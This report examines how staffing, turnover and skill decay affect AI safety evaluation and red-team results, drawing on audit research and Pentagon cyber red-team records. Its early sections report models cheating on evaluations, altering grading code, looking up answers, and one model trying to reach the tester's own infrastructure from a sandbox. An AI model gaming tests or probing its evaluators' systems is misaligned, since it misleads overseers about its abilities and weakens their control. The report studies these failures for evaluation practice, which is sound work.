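# Staffing, retention and skill continuity in AI safety evaluation and red-team teams

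## What evaluation and red-team staff do, and where staffing can affect a result

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, run to inform a safety decision such as whether to release the model. A red team attacks or misuses a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before others do. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red" side played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security, where red-teamers try to break into a client's network. Red-teaming an AI model often means prompting a chatbot repeatedly, with changing tactics, until it does something its developer has forbidden. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices for this. Many people also use "red-teaming" loosely for tests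 of ability.

Few people do this work, and a single test involves several of them. Whether a resignation or a vacancy spoils the result depends on which person is missing.

### One test, from threat to report

Before staff can test whether a new model could help someone break into a company's computers, they have to decide which route to harm the test should represent. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) calls this risk modelling. Its staff trace how an ability such as writing code could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), this often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Beth Barnes, co-founder of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, described this step in *AI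 Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Her staff start from a story of how something very bad happens, work out what the model would have to do in it, and turn those activities into tasks they can code and run repeatedly, losing some realism in the process.

The skill needed here is domain knowledge, and a team without it tests the wrong thing. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a weak score in one area is poor evidence that the model is also weak in an area nobody thought to test. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes the general point that attackers, human or automated, cannot find a harm left out of the predefined set they work within. In Gaikwad's example, non-English prompts to a current open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) produced harms that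 English benchmarks had missed. Automated attackers may well search a fixed list of harms more thoroughly and cheaply than people do, but someone still has to write the list, so automation may not make staffing a minor matter.

Staff then build the task and a sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which the model attempts it. UK AISI often hides a "flag", a string of characters, inside a simulated system and asks the model to hack its way to it. This takes both software engineers and domain experts, and much of the work is tedious checking. Barnes said that a new data set is by default broken in a number of dumb ways. For example, a task may work on a researcher's laptop but be impossible in a data centre because a website identifies the model as a bot when it connects from there. She found it hardest to work on specialised cyber tasks that no one on her team understood. For its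 question-and-answer tests, UK AISI typically has people or AI systems answer the questions in two or three rounds, and staff revise the test after each round.

If the expert is missing, the team cannot tell an impossible task from a hard one, and it may record a model's failure on an impossible task as a lack of ability. This is a false negative, meaning that the test reports no problem when there is one. A poor sandbox can also be a hazard. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a cyber test that staff had accidentally misconfigured so that no model could solve it. While trying to cheat, the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

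Once the task is ready, testers work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability in a test. They reword the instructions, give the model a command line, sample many answers and keep the best, or wrap the model in a scaffold (software that lets it take many steps and feeds the results back to it). The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. How much effort testers put into elicitation depends on the attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that testers decide this in advance, using simple jailbreak prompts to represent a beginner, and fine-tuning (further training of the model) and custom scaffolds to represent an expert.

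UK AISI's staff call elicitation part science, part craft. The craft is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down. Key-person dependence, where only one or two people on a team can do a task, is probably most likely in elicitation. If those people are away, the test understates what the model can do. Some evidence suggests this risk is limited. Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before its release and forecast how soon the public would get more out of it than they had. The public's gains were at the low end of the forecast, so a small, competent team had not missed much, at least with one model in 2023. Barnes added that she had no systematic way to rule out some trick that nobody had tried yet.

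Staff then have to grade the attempts. A flag is easy to check. Open-ended answers need a human expert, or a second language model that grades against a rubric and that staff must calibrate against experts' scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores were misleading. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR built, produced a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other cases, agents inflated their scores by looking up the answers in online blogs or altering the code that judged them. The AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. This work requires patience and knowledge of what an honest solution looks like. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of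 Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for people who can "spot bugs in transcripts". Without such a reader, a team does not know whether its score is too high or too low.

Interpreting results takes a different sort of judgement from staff. For the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025), staff examined 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 cyber tasks, with ten attempts per model at each task. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages declared the task unsolvable. All of this looks like inability if staff see only the pass rate, but a determined attacker might get round much of it. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and treat any alarming output as a sign of danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*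 (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. Someone trained in study design would also ask for a baseline of what people could have done with a web search, which the paper says red-team reports rarely include.

The team then has to report its findings to a company or a minister, usually under time pressure. The testing window is the time testers have with a model before a release or training decision. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for a light automated test, including the report, and several weeks for a deep test with full expert red-teaming. To save time, its staff write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get the model. They cannot settle the final prompts and tool settings in advance, because those depend on the model. So they have to do the work that relies most on tacit knowledge during the testing window, when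 there is no time to train a replacement.

### Four groups of employers

AI companies' internal teams get access to a model first and know it best. They test it before release, often with outside specialists, and publish their findings in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research build their own tests and also run them at the companies' invitation. Government institutes add a national-security remit. The main two are UK AISI and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and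 chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Finally, contract and crowd workers write questions, attempt tasks to provide a human score for comparison, grade answers, and attack models at large public events.

None of these groups can do this work alone. Outside testers need the companies to provide a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also wants regular technical talks with the company staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. If those staff leave, the government's tests also get worse. In a cyber exercise it described in August 2026, AISI could switch off the developers' misuse filters only because it was a trusted testing partner. In turn, AISI tells Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the weaknesses it finds.

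Evaluators depend on contractors for rare expertise. Barnes said a task is much easier to build and check when contractors can do it than when only top machine-learning engineers can. When METR had a research engineer from Anthropic try one of its tasks, the engineer spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed, and scored nothing. Because one expert's score is an unreliable baseline, evaluators have to find several experts. Employers also hire from one another, so one group's recruitment can mean that another loses staff. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job notice (2026) advertises the chance to work with former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff.

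### What makes a result reliable

A reliable testing programme produces few false negatives, covers a wide range of harms, gives repeatable results, and allows fair comparisons between models.

No team can eliminate false negatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates red-teaming as effective but says that red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Expert red-teaming takes so much human effort that it usually covers fewer areas than automated tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), certain faults in AI agents may appear only in real use. Even a fully staffed team testing before release would miss those faults.

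Repeatability is weak in red-teaming because UK AISI's testers usually try each scenario only once. CSET would expect results to shift when the red team's members change, but a single attempt can't show whether a different result is due to the tester or to chance. In automated tests, engineers are responsible for repeatability. UK AISI's notice makes its research engineers responsible for "reliability, speed, and reproducibility".

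Comparability is the easiest of the four to lose without noticing. Suppose a gifted prompt-writer joins a team between its test of one model and its test of the next. The second model will look more capable by some unknown amount, and readers will attribute the whole difference to the model. If the same person leaves, progress will seem to have slowed. Test budgets have a similar effect. A mid-2026 entry in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Better elicitation reduces false negatives, but it also breaks the comparison with last year's figures unless the team has time to retest the old models.

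### Five staffing problems

Turnover is the share of staff who leave a team in a year, whether by choice or not. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports departures from CAISSI but gives no count. A departure reduces a team's output even after the post is filled, because a new hire needs time, called ramp time, to reach the output of an experienced colleague.

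CAISSI has also had changes of leadership, which are separate from tester turnover and may keep results from being published even when every tester is in post. A director hired in April 2026 was gone within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. CAISSI did stop publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Outsiders cannot tell whether publication stopped because testers had left, because there was no permanent director to approve the reports, or because someone higher up did not want them published. Only the first would be tester turnover, and each would need a different remedy.

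A team is understaffed when it has fewer competent people than its assigned work needs, even if no posts are vacant. This can happen without anyone leaving if the workload grows. METR says in its job advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed they would need to be a fixed part of regulation. Employers have reason to emphasize need when they recruit, but few would volunteer doubts about their own reliability without cause.

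Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. UK AISI's plan reserves its most demanding work, such as full expert red-teaming and studies with human volunteers, for models that have already produced worrying results in cheaper tests. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it could also lead to skill decay. In a hypothetical case, a specialist could go a year without running such a study and be out of practice when one is urgently needed.

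Better models can also make a skill obsolete while someone still practices it. METR's best-known measure, Time Horizon, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It is now close to saturation, meaning that the best models do so well that it barely separates them, and METR expects to be running a replacement over the next 6 to 18 months. Scaffolds also become outdated, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which publicly available scaffolds worked less well after companies trained their models further. Keeping every employee would not help with either problem. A team needs skill continuity, the ability to keep doing its tests to the same standard while its members change and the models improve.

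### Why the link is hard to observe

Showing that turnover makes results worse would require knowing who left and what the team then missed, and both are hard to find out. Teams rarely publish how many people leave, though they may announce new hires, as UK AISI did in February 2024 when it reported taking on 23 researchers. Companies disclose little about their red-teaming, partly for good security reasons, so outsiders often cannot learn who tested a model or for how long.

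A model with a missed flaw looks safe until somebody else finds the flaw. UK AISI says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Known errors are also a biased sample. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues gathered came to light because someone had time to read the logs, and a team too stretched to read them would have had no errors to report. Counting published mistakes might therefore make the best-staffed teams look the least reliable.

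When a flaw surfaces after release, testers may have missed it because the team lacked the right expert, because the testing window was too short, or because the method could not have found it regardless of who used it. Distinguishing these causes would require personnel records matched to test results. Hospitals and some other employers have kept comparable records for decades, but AI testers have not.

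## What studies of other occupations show about turnover, understaffing and skill decay

Nobody has matched departures among AI testers to later mistakes, but researchers have done this for financial auditors, whose work is similar in several ways. An auditor judges a product that another company made, depends on that company for access, works to a deadline, and may miss a fault that nobody notices for years. Other occupations are less similar, but research on them gives an idea of how large the effects of turnover usually are.

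### Turnover and performance in general

Employers often assign a fixed cost to each departure. Boudreau, writing for CFO.com, pointed out that if each avoided departure saves 1.5 times the employee's salary, it is easy to calculate high returns from reducing turnover. He thought the reality might be more complex, based on a meta-analysis that pooled 48 studies of turnover and organisational performance.

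*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) found a correlation of −.12 between turnover and measures of quality and safety. The correlation was −.10 for customer service and −.08 for turnover among managers. A correlation of −.12 means that a workplace whose turnover is one standard deviation above average tends to score 0.12 standard deviations below average on quality or safety. Turnover would account for about 1.4% of the variation in quality or safety between workplaces. These effects are small, even though they come from the conditions in which the link was stronger than usual.

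Four years later, in *Collective turnover*, Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2017) combined 2,149 effect sizes from 159 studies. The overall relationship was again negative, and it was more negative where managers were also leaving. They also found that one departure makes others more likely, which matters a good deal for small teams, as the arithmetic further on shows.

An average over so many kinds of workplace is a poor guide to any one of them. This average includes manufacturing and transport firms, where a manager can often hire someone who already knows the job, so it's hard to infer how much a team of specialists would lose when someone leaves.

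### Auditors who leave, and the errors their offices miss

In *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2022) used the résumés of more than 106,000 auditors at the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, to measure turnover at each local office. Clients of offices with higher turnover were more likely to restate, or correct, annual reports they had already published. Those offices were also more likely to give a wrong opinion on a client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its books.

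A restatement is accounting's closest equivalent to a false negative, because the auditor approved figures that turned out to be wrong. *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), published by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), cites academic research that treats restatements as the cleanest measure of audit failure, but they cover only the errors that someone eventually found.

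Ma and colleagues found more harm when the people leaving were experienced, when the office was already short of staff, and when people had chosen to go. The harm was greatest for complex clients and for those whose value lay largely in intangible assets such as patents. It was weaker for clients whose products resembled those of the office's other clients, presumably because a colleague could take over without learning a new business. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 65,000 résumés from the job site Indeed, most of the harm came from losing auditors with four to eight years' experience. It was also greater where the firm had audited the same client for a long time. Both findings suggest that the harm came from losing knowledge of particular clients, since any qualified accountant could supply the general knowledge.

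Joshua Khavis and Brandon Szerwo of the University at Buffalo found a similar result using online job profiles from 20 large US accounting firms between 2010 and 2017. Richter (2025) reports in *New UB research directly links auditor turnover to decline in audit quality* that high turnover reduced audit quality, raised clients' costs and led more clients to change auditors. Khavis told Richter that turnover in public accounting "can easily exceed 20% per year", so these studies cover a profession that has had decades to adapt to high turnover.

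Belgium has better data because its audit firms must file statements of how many people they hired and lost, and why. Linde Kerckhofs and three colleagues studied the statements of 27 firms from 2009 to 2017. *Researchers study impact of audit employee turnover in a private company setting*, a summary of their 2026 paper by Kerckhofs's business school, IÉSEG, reports that audit quality fell as turnover rose, but that voluntary departures and abnormally high turnover accounted for the fall. Dismissals did no measurable harm and may have been associated with better audits. Firms coped better when they replaced leavers quickly and had more partners per employee.

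Departures may still not be the cause of the bad audits, since bad management might both drive people away and lead to mistakes. Abramova, Hann and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Auditor Turnover*, attribute the profession's high attrition to demanding working conditions, which could easily cause errors too. In the earlier version of their paper, Ma and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking at turnover that came from job opportunities outside the firm, because a good local job market gives people a reason to leave whether or not their office is well run. The results held up for this kind of turnover.

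A fair objection would be that the client's accountants, who write the accounts, are also more likely to leave when the job market is good.

In a 2026 study described by Accounting Today in *Accounting staff departures can lead to financial turmoil*, Khavis and other researchers followed the accounting departments of more than 1,600 companies from 2008 to 2021. Reporting quality was lower where accountants had left and where inexperienced ones had joined. Some restatements that look like the auditor's failure may therefore begin with turnover at the client. AI evaluators have the same problem, since their results depend partly on experienced staff at the developer.

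Most of this research relies on résumés because American audit firms don't have to publish their turnover. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made them report retention rates for partners and managers. Its formula left out anyone who joined and left within the same 12 months, so a firm could have lost several new managers and still reported perfect retention. After wide opposition from the industry, the board withdrew the rule in February 2025, before it took effect (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025), the board wanted to be sure that the SEC under the new administration would support any final version.

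### Too much work for the people who stay

Brant Christensen, Nathan Newton and Mike Wilkins studied turnover and workload using internal data from one of the largest global accounting firms. They concluded that audits were less accurate when teams had little continuity, when people worked long hours, and when junior staff had too many clients (Florida State University, *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality*).

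In a survey of more than 700 auditors, respondents were working on average five hours a week beyond the point at which they believed quality began to fall, and often 20 hours beyond it at the peak of the busy season. They named deadlines and staff shortages among the main reasons. The survey is weak evidence by itself, because people who want a lighter load have some reason to answer this way.

*Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* compares offices' actual busy-season workloads with the quality of their audits. Heavier workloads were associated with worse audits at firms of every size, but the drop in quality affected smaller listed companies at the Big Four and larger ones, which have to file their accounts sooner, at other firms. The paper attributes this difference to fatigue setting in at different points of the season. Alternatively, stretched offices, at least at the Big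 Four, may protect their most important clients. An AI testing team might do the same by putting its best people on the most prominent model and testing the others less thoroughly.

Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024), in *The economics of audit production*, found that the characteristics of middle managers explained more of an audit's effectiveness than those of the lead and review partners. This fits the finding about auditors with four to eight years' experience. If AI testing works similarly, a team that kept its well-known leaders but lost its middle managers could lose much of its ability to find faults.

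Aobdia and colleagues also found that audits were more effective when the team did more of the work in the early phases. Auditors can start on a client's books months before the year ends. UK AISI similarly approves its experiments before a model arrives, but it cannot begin elicitation until it has the model. AI evaluators therefore have less room than auditors to spread a heavy workload over the year.

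### Forgetting by organisations and by individuals

Economists have a standard way to test whether organisations lose know-how, which is to treat experience as a stock. Each month the firm keeps some fraction of last month's stock and adds its latest output. A fraction of 1 means nothing is lost, while a fraction well below 1 means that work done two years ago no longer makes today's work any faster.

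The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the yards lost know-how quickly, but that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity. Thompson (2007) used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He estimated much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will slow down even if it has lost no know-how, and an analysis that ignores the switch can mistake the slowdown for forgetting. Anyone comparing an AI testing team's output before and after a change of test suite would have the same difficulty.

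Shipyards may also be a poor guide because much of their knowledge is in equipment, drawings and the layout of the yard, which stay when a welder leaves. Ambulance crews depend more on individual skill. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their workers to separate the effect of people leaving from that of people who stay getting out of practice. They found that the companies did lose ability gained through experience, and that individual skill decay was a sizable part of the loss, which means a team can lose ability even without turnover.

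Forgetting can affect quality as well as speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and concludes that forgetting affected the suppliers' gains.

Psychologists have measured skill decay in individuals directly by training people, waiting, and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. The loss was 0.01 standard deviations just after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 means the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished the training. Skills faded more on cognitive tasks and tasks that reward accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that reward speed. Reading a transcript for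 signs of cheating is a cognitive task that rewards accuracy, so it is among the kinds of skill that fade fastest.

The figure of 1.4 is probably too high for people at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pools 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and gives an average loss of 0.38. For gaps longer than a day, the losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. There is also little evidence on long gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) collects 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It notes that earlier reviews used few studies and mostly short intervals.

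AI testers rarely stop work altogether. Someone who hasn't run a study with human volunteers for a year has probably been designing other tests, and some of that practice will carry over. Skill decay is most worrying for tasks that come up rarely and resemble nothing else the team does, which is partly why staff in some safety-critical occupations have to requalify.

### The case that some turnover helps

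One argument for turnover is that weaker performers are the ones who leave. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) pools 24 studies of 7,717 people and finds a correlation of −0.28 between performance and turnover, meaning that better performers were less likely to leave. If the same were true of AI testers, moderate turnover would raise a team's average ability. But the results varied a great deal between studies, and the pattern could easily reverse in a field where employers compete for a few proven experts. The auditor studies also count against the argument, because voluntary departures should have done little harm if most of the people leaving were weaker staff. The Belgian finding on dismissals supports the narrower claim that a firm may do better when it removes people who do poor work.

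Another argument for turnover is that it protects independence. An auditor who returns to the same client every year may become friendly with its managers or repeat last year's checks. For this reason, many countries require the partner who leads an audit to hand over the client after a fixed period. AI evaluators may be more exposed to this risk than auditors, because they often test at a company's invitation and may later want a job there. The usual reply is that long experience with a client lets an auditor notice when something is wrong.

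Figures on companies that change their audit firm appear to support the reply. *Changing Auditors?* (2025), a summary of PCAOB data from 2005 to 2024, reports that about 3% of companies a year made a major restatement. Just under 30% of these restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditor in a typical year. These averages imply that about 8% of companies with a new auditor made a major restatement, compared with about 2.4% of the others.

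A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so when one follows a change of auditor, in many cases the new auditor may have found an error that the old one missed, as supporters of rotation would hope. Companies in trouble may also be more likely both to change auditors and to have errors in their books. The figures can't separate these explanations. Similarly, if a new AI red team found a flaw soon after taking over, the old team might have been careless, or the new one might only have different habits.

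Turnover may also bring in new ideas. Someone who arrives from another laboratory may know an elicitation method that nobody on the team has tried. The curved relationship that Hancock, Allen and Soelberg found could mean that some turnover is better than none, or that the first few departures cause most of the harm.

The auditor studies suggest that a team can get most of the benefits of a fresh perspective without resignations. A partner who rotates off a client stays at the firm and can answer questions about that client. When someone resigns, the team has to replace their knowledge while also finding a new perspective. The evidence for relying on resignations is much weaker than the evidence for rotation. A testing team that wants a fresh perspective could move people between tests or exchange staff with another evaluator for a few months.

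### What changes in a team of twenty

The direction of the auditor findings probably carries over to AI testing. Voluntary departures of experienced people do the most harm, and the harm is greater where the work is complex and no colleague does anything similar, as in most specialist posts on an AI testing team. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Accountants follow written standards and hold common qualifications, so a firm can hire someone who already knows most of the job. AI testing has far fewer of both, so a replacement probably has more to learn. But its methods also go out of date quickly, so some of what a departing tester knows would soon have lost its value.

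A rough calculation can illustrate how much work a small team could lose when people leave, though its figures are assumptions that nobody has measured. Suppose a team has 20 posts and a quarter of its people leave each year. Each vacated post stays empty for four months. For the next six months, the new hire works at half the normal output and takes up 20% of a colleague's time.

With each departure, the team loses a third of a year's work to the vacancy, a quarter to the new hire's slower output, and a tenth from the colleague's time. The total is 0.68 of a year, or about eight months of one person's work. Five departures are equivalent to losing about 3.4 posts, or 17% of the team.

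Turnover can also leave a test system with nobody who understands it. Suppose the team runs ten systems, each understood only by a different pair of people, and each person decides independently whether to leave. At 25% annual turnover, the chance that both members of a given pair leave within the year is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten pairs is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰, or about 48%.

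| Yearly turnover | Departures | Posts of output lost | Share of capacity lost | Chance that at least one system loses both experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.4 | 7% | 10% |
| 25% | 5 | 3.4 | 17% | 48% |
| 40% | 8 | 5.5 | 27% | 83% |

Lost capacity rises in proportion to turnover, but the risk of losing both experts rises much faster at first. As turnover goes from 10% to 25%, lost capacity grows two and a half times and the risk grows nearly fivefold. A manager who tracks only total output would miss this, because the team could still be handling 83% of its normal workload when no remaining member understands one of its systems.

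Filling posts in two months instead of four would reduce the team's lost capacity from about 17% to about 13%, which is consistent with the Belgian finding on quick replacement. Faster hiring reduces key-person dependence only if the new hire learns the system before the other expert leaves. The 48% figure is too high for a team that manages this, because it includes every year in which both experts leave, even if they leave ten months apart.

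The 48% estimate is too low if departures cluster, as the research on contagion suggests they do. Two people who work on the same system are likely to be friends, have the same manager and hear from the same recruiters. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between their decisions, the chance of losing both people on at least one system rises from 48% to 65%. If people leave independently, training a third person on every system would reduce the chance of losing everyone trained on at least one system to about 15% or less.

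A small team's turnover is also hard to interpret because it varies by chance. If each of 20 people has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, eight or more will leave in about 10% of years, and two or fewer will leave in about another 10%. An outsider who sees eight departures in a year can't tell whether the team has a serious problem or had bad luck, although the team loses the same amount of work either way.

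## What the Pentagon's test office has recorded about its cyber red teams

A problem that recurs year after year in a small team is harder to put down to luck than a single bad year. The US Defense Department has a long record of such a problem with its cyber red teams, which break into military networks to show what an enemy could do. The record comes from the annual reports of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that judges whether weapons and networks would work in combat. The office already had too few qualified red teams in fiscal 2017, and it was still asking for more in March 2026.

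### How the teams work

Many of the attacks take place during exercises, in which a command's staff rehearse a war for a week or two. The red team breaks into the command's networks, often with stolen passwords, because defenders are less likely to notice those than hacking tools. It then moves from machine to machine, looking for information or controls the mission depends on. According to DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, red teams that year stole critical information at will and helped the people playing the enemy use it against the command. Red teams also attack new weapons and software during operational tests. DOT&E monitored cyber tests for 36 such programmes in the fiscal year that ended in September 2019.

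The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the red teams. DOT&E listed eight certified teams in fiscal 2019. The Air Force and the Army had two each, and the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA had one each. Other units cannot easily replace them. According to DOT&E's *FY17 Cybersecurity*, the teams that defended military networks included people who could play an attacker, but they lacked the certification and skills that a red team needs to operate on the department's networks.

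Network defenders learn exactly how the red team got in so that they can fix the weakness, and assessors may return to check the repair. At one command in fiscal 2018, staff fixed every weakness within 60 days. DOT&E also sends commanders classified reports and uses cyber tests to decide whether a new system could survive an attack. A weakness that the red team misses can therefore remain on a network and make a new system look safer than it is.

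### The record from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2025

In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that the services' red teams lacked the capacity to meet the demand from tests, assessments and exercises, and that a growing number of operational tests ran into conflicts and delays. It advised the department to look for more ways to keep skilled people. It considered hiring, training and keeping them more efficient than buying the latest technology, but also more difficult.

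A year later, DOT&E's fiscal 2018 chapter, *Cybersecurity*, described "numerous losses of master-level Red Teamers" to commercial jobs that paid more or required less travel. On several occasions no red team was available for an assessment. Reviews of several teams found that the best ones were "overscheduled and overwhelmed by workload", presumably because they were most in demand. Teams also lacked the time and money to develop new tools.

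One Army red team took part in more than 200 events that year, or about four a week. It met its objectives in most of them, but DOT&E saw a growing number of cases in which the team needed more time. The office said this was because the networks had become harder to break into and the team had not had long enough to prepare its attacks.

By fiscal 2019 the skills of several certified teams had "atrophied" so far that DOT&E could no longer use the teams effectively, and it was unclear whether they would keep their certification. The office blamed a lack of expertise and resources. Most teams could imitate an attacker of moderate ability at best, and none could routinely imitate an advanced state attacker. DOT&E warned, much as it had the year before, that assessments without a fully realistic enemy might leave commanders and network owners with "a false sense of confidence" about the attacks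 they faced.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reported that the teams were "stretched thin by high demand" in fiscal 2021. Then the pandemic made private employers more attractive. In its fiscal 2022 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the office wrote that companies were offering the best military cyber operators high salaries and remote work, and that many were accepting. It said that "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" limited the department's ability to test itself against a simulated hostile state.

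The fiscal 2023 chapter, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, gives the bleakest account, reporting that red teams had lost many of their journeyman and master-level operators over several years. DOT&E expected the recovery to take many years and significantly more money. The loss of journeymen matters because they would have become the next masters. Accounting firms also seem to suffer most from losing mid-career staff.

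DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the department needs more trained red teams and that its cyber teams must be "fully staffed and trained" on new methods of attack. The office wants more expertise in cloud systems, radio-frequency links and artificial intelligence. It also plans to study the effect of recent cuts to the department's testing workforce. In August 2025 another Pentagon organisation assessed the security of the department's cloud office software. DOT&E did not have the staff to observe the assessment, so it planned to review the other organisation's report instead.

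The office reported events more precisely than staff losses. It called the losses "numerous" or said that teams had lost "many" operators, which is too vague to yield a turnover rate. DOT&E's programme for assessing commands and services supported 54 events in fiscal 2018, 44 in 2019, 45 in 2021 and 49 in 2022, while the office kept reporting that demand was rising. If the teams had reached their limit, output would stay flat like this even as demand rose. However, commands also cancelled or shrank exercises because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and a single event can last anywhere from days to months.

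### What the office measured and what it judged

DOT&E's argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker towards the end.

| Step in the argument | What the office relied on | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people leave for private firms | Reports of losses in fiscal 2018, 2022 and 2023 | Observation without a count |
| Teams become overloaded and lose skills | Reviews of several teams, and assessments for which no team was available | Observation without a before-and-after comparison |
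| Teams imitate the enemy less well | A comparison of the teams with intelligence about foreign attackers | Assessment that found several causes |
| Tests miss weaknesses | Longer attacks that found additional weaknesses | Observation in which time varied, not staffing |
| Commanders become overconfident | The warning about false confidence | Judgement |
| Systems fail in war | A forecast in fiscal 2023 | Prediction |

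When DOT&E compared the red teams with foreign attackers in fiscal 2021, the gaps it found most often were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules for exercises and a lack of planning for a whole campaign. More staff would help with most of these but would not change the rules. Those in charge of an exercise seldom let a red team do realistic damage, because it could ruin the rest of the training. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E also complained that intelligence about advanced attackers was so highly classified that assessment teams could not fully imitate those attackers.

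The office's explanation for the false confidence also changed between reports. In fiscal 2017 it blamed short exercises with few realistic attacks. In fiscal 2018 and 2019 it linked the false confidence to the gap between its red teams and real attackers, and in fiscal 2021 it blamed the limits that commands put on red teams. The 2017 and 2021 reports suggest that commanders would still get a flattering result from a fully staffed red team if they gave it five days and forbade it to break anything. Quoting only the 2019 warning could therefore easily lead readers to think that full staffing would solve the problem.

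The best evidence that a weaker attack misses real flaws comes from what DOT&E calls persistent cyber operations, in which a red team may work on a network for months, quietly exploring it and extending its access. DOT&E reported that these operations had uncovered a number of critical vulnerabilities that nobody had detected before. It did not publish a controlled comparison, and a second look at any network might turn up something new. Still, the finding suggests that a staff shortage can lead teams to miss flaws by reducing the time they spend on a network. In fiscal 2021, there were so few planners and operators that these operations were, in DOT&E's words, "more 'part-time' than persistent".

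A failed attack is harder to interpret. In at least two commands in fiscal 2022, red teams could not break in or could not move around after being given access. DOT&E credited the commands' staff, who had hardened their networks. But the same chapter describes rapid losses of experienced operators, so the failures could also mean that the red teams had become less skilled.

I think there is reason to side with DOT&E on this, at least in part.

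In fiscal 2017 the networks that resisted the red teams were mostly small, with at least one defender for every few hundred accounts, while red teams moved easily and undetected through an Air Force network with about 800,000 users. If the only change had been that the red teams were less skilled, they should have done worse everywhere. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E again found that red teams generally succeeded once they got past a network's outer defences. These findings do not show that a foreign intelligence service would also have failed against the hardened networks.

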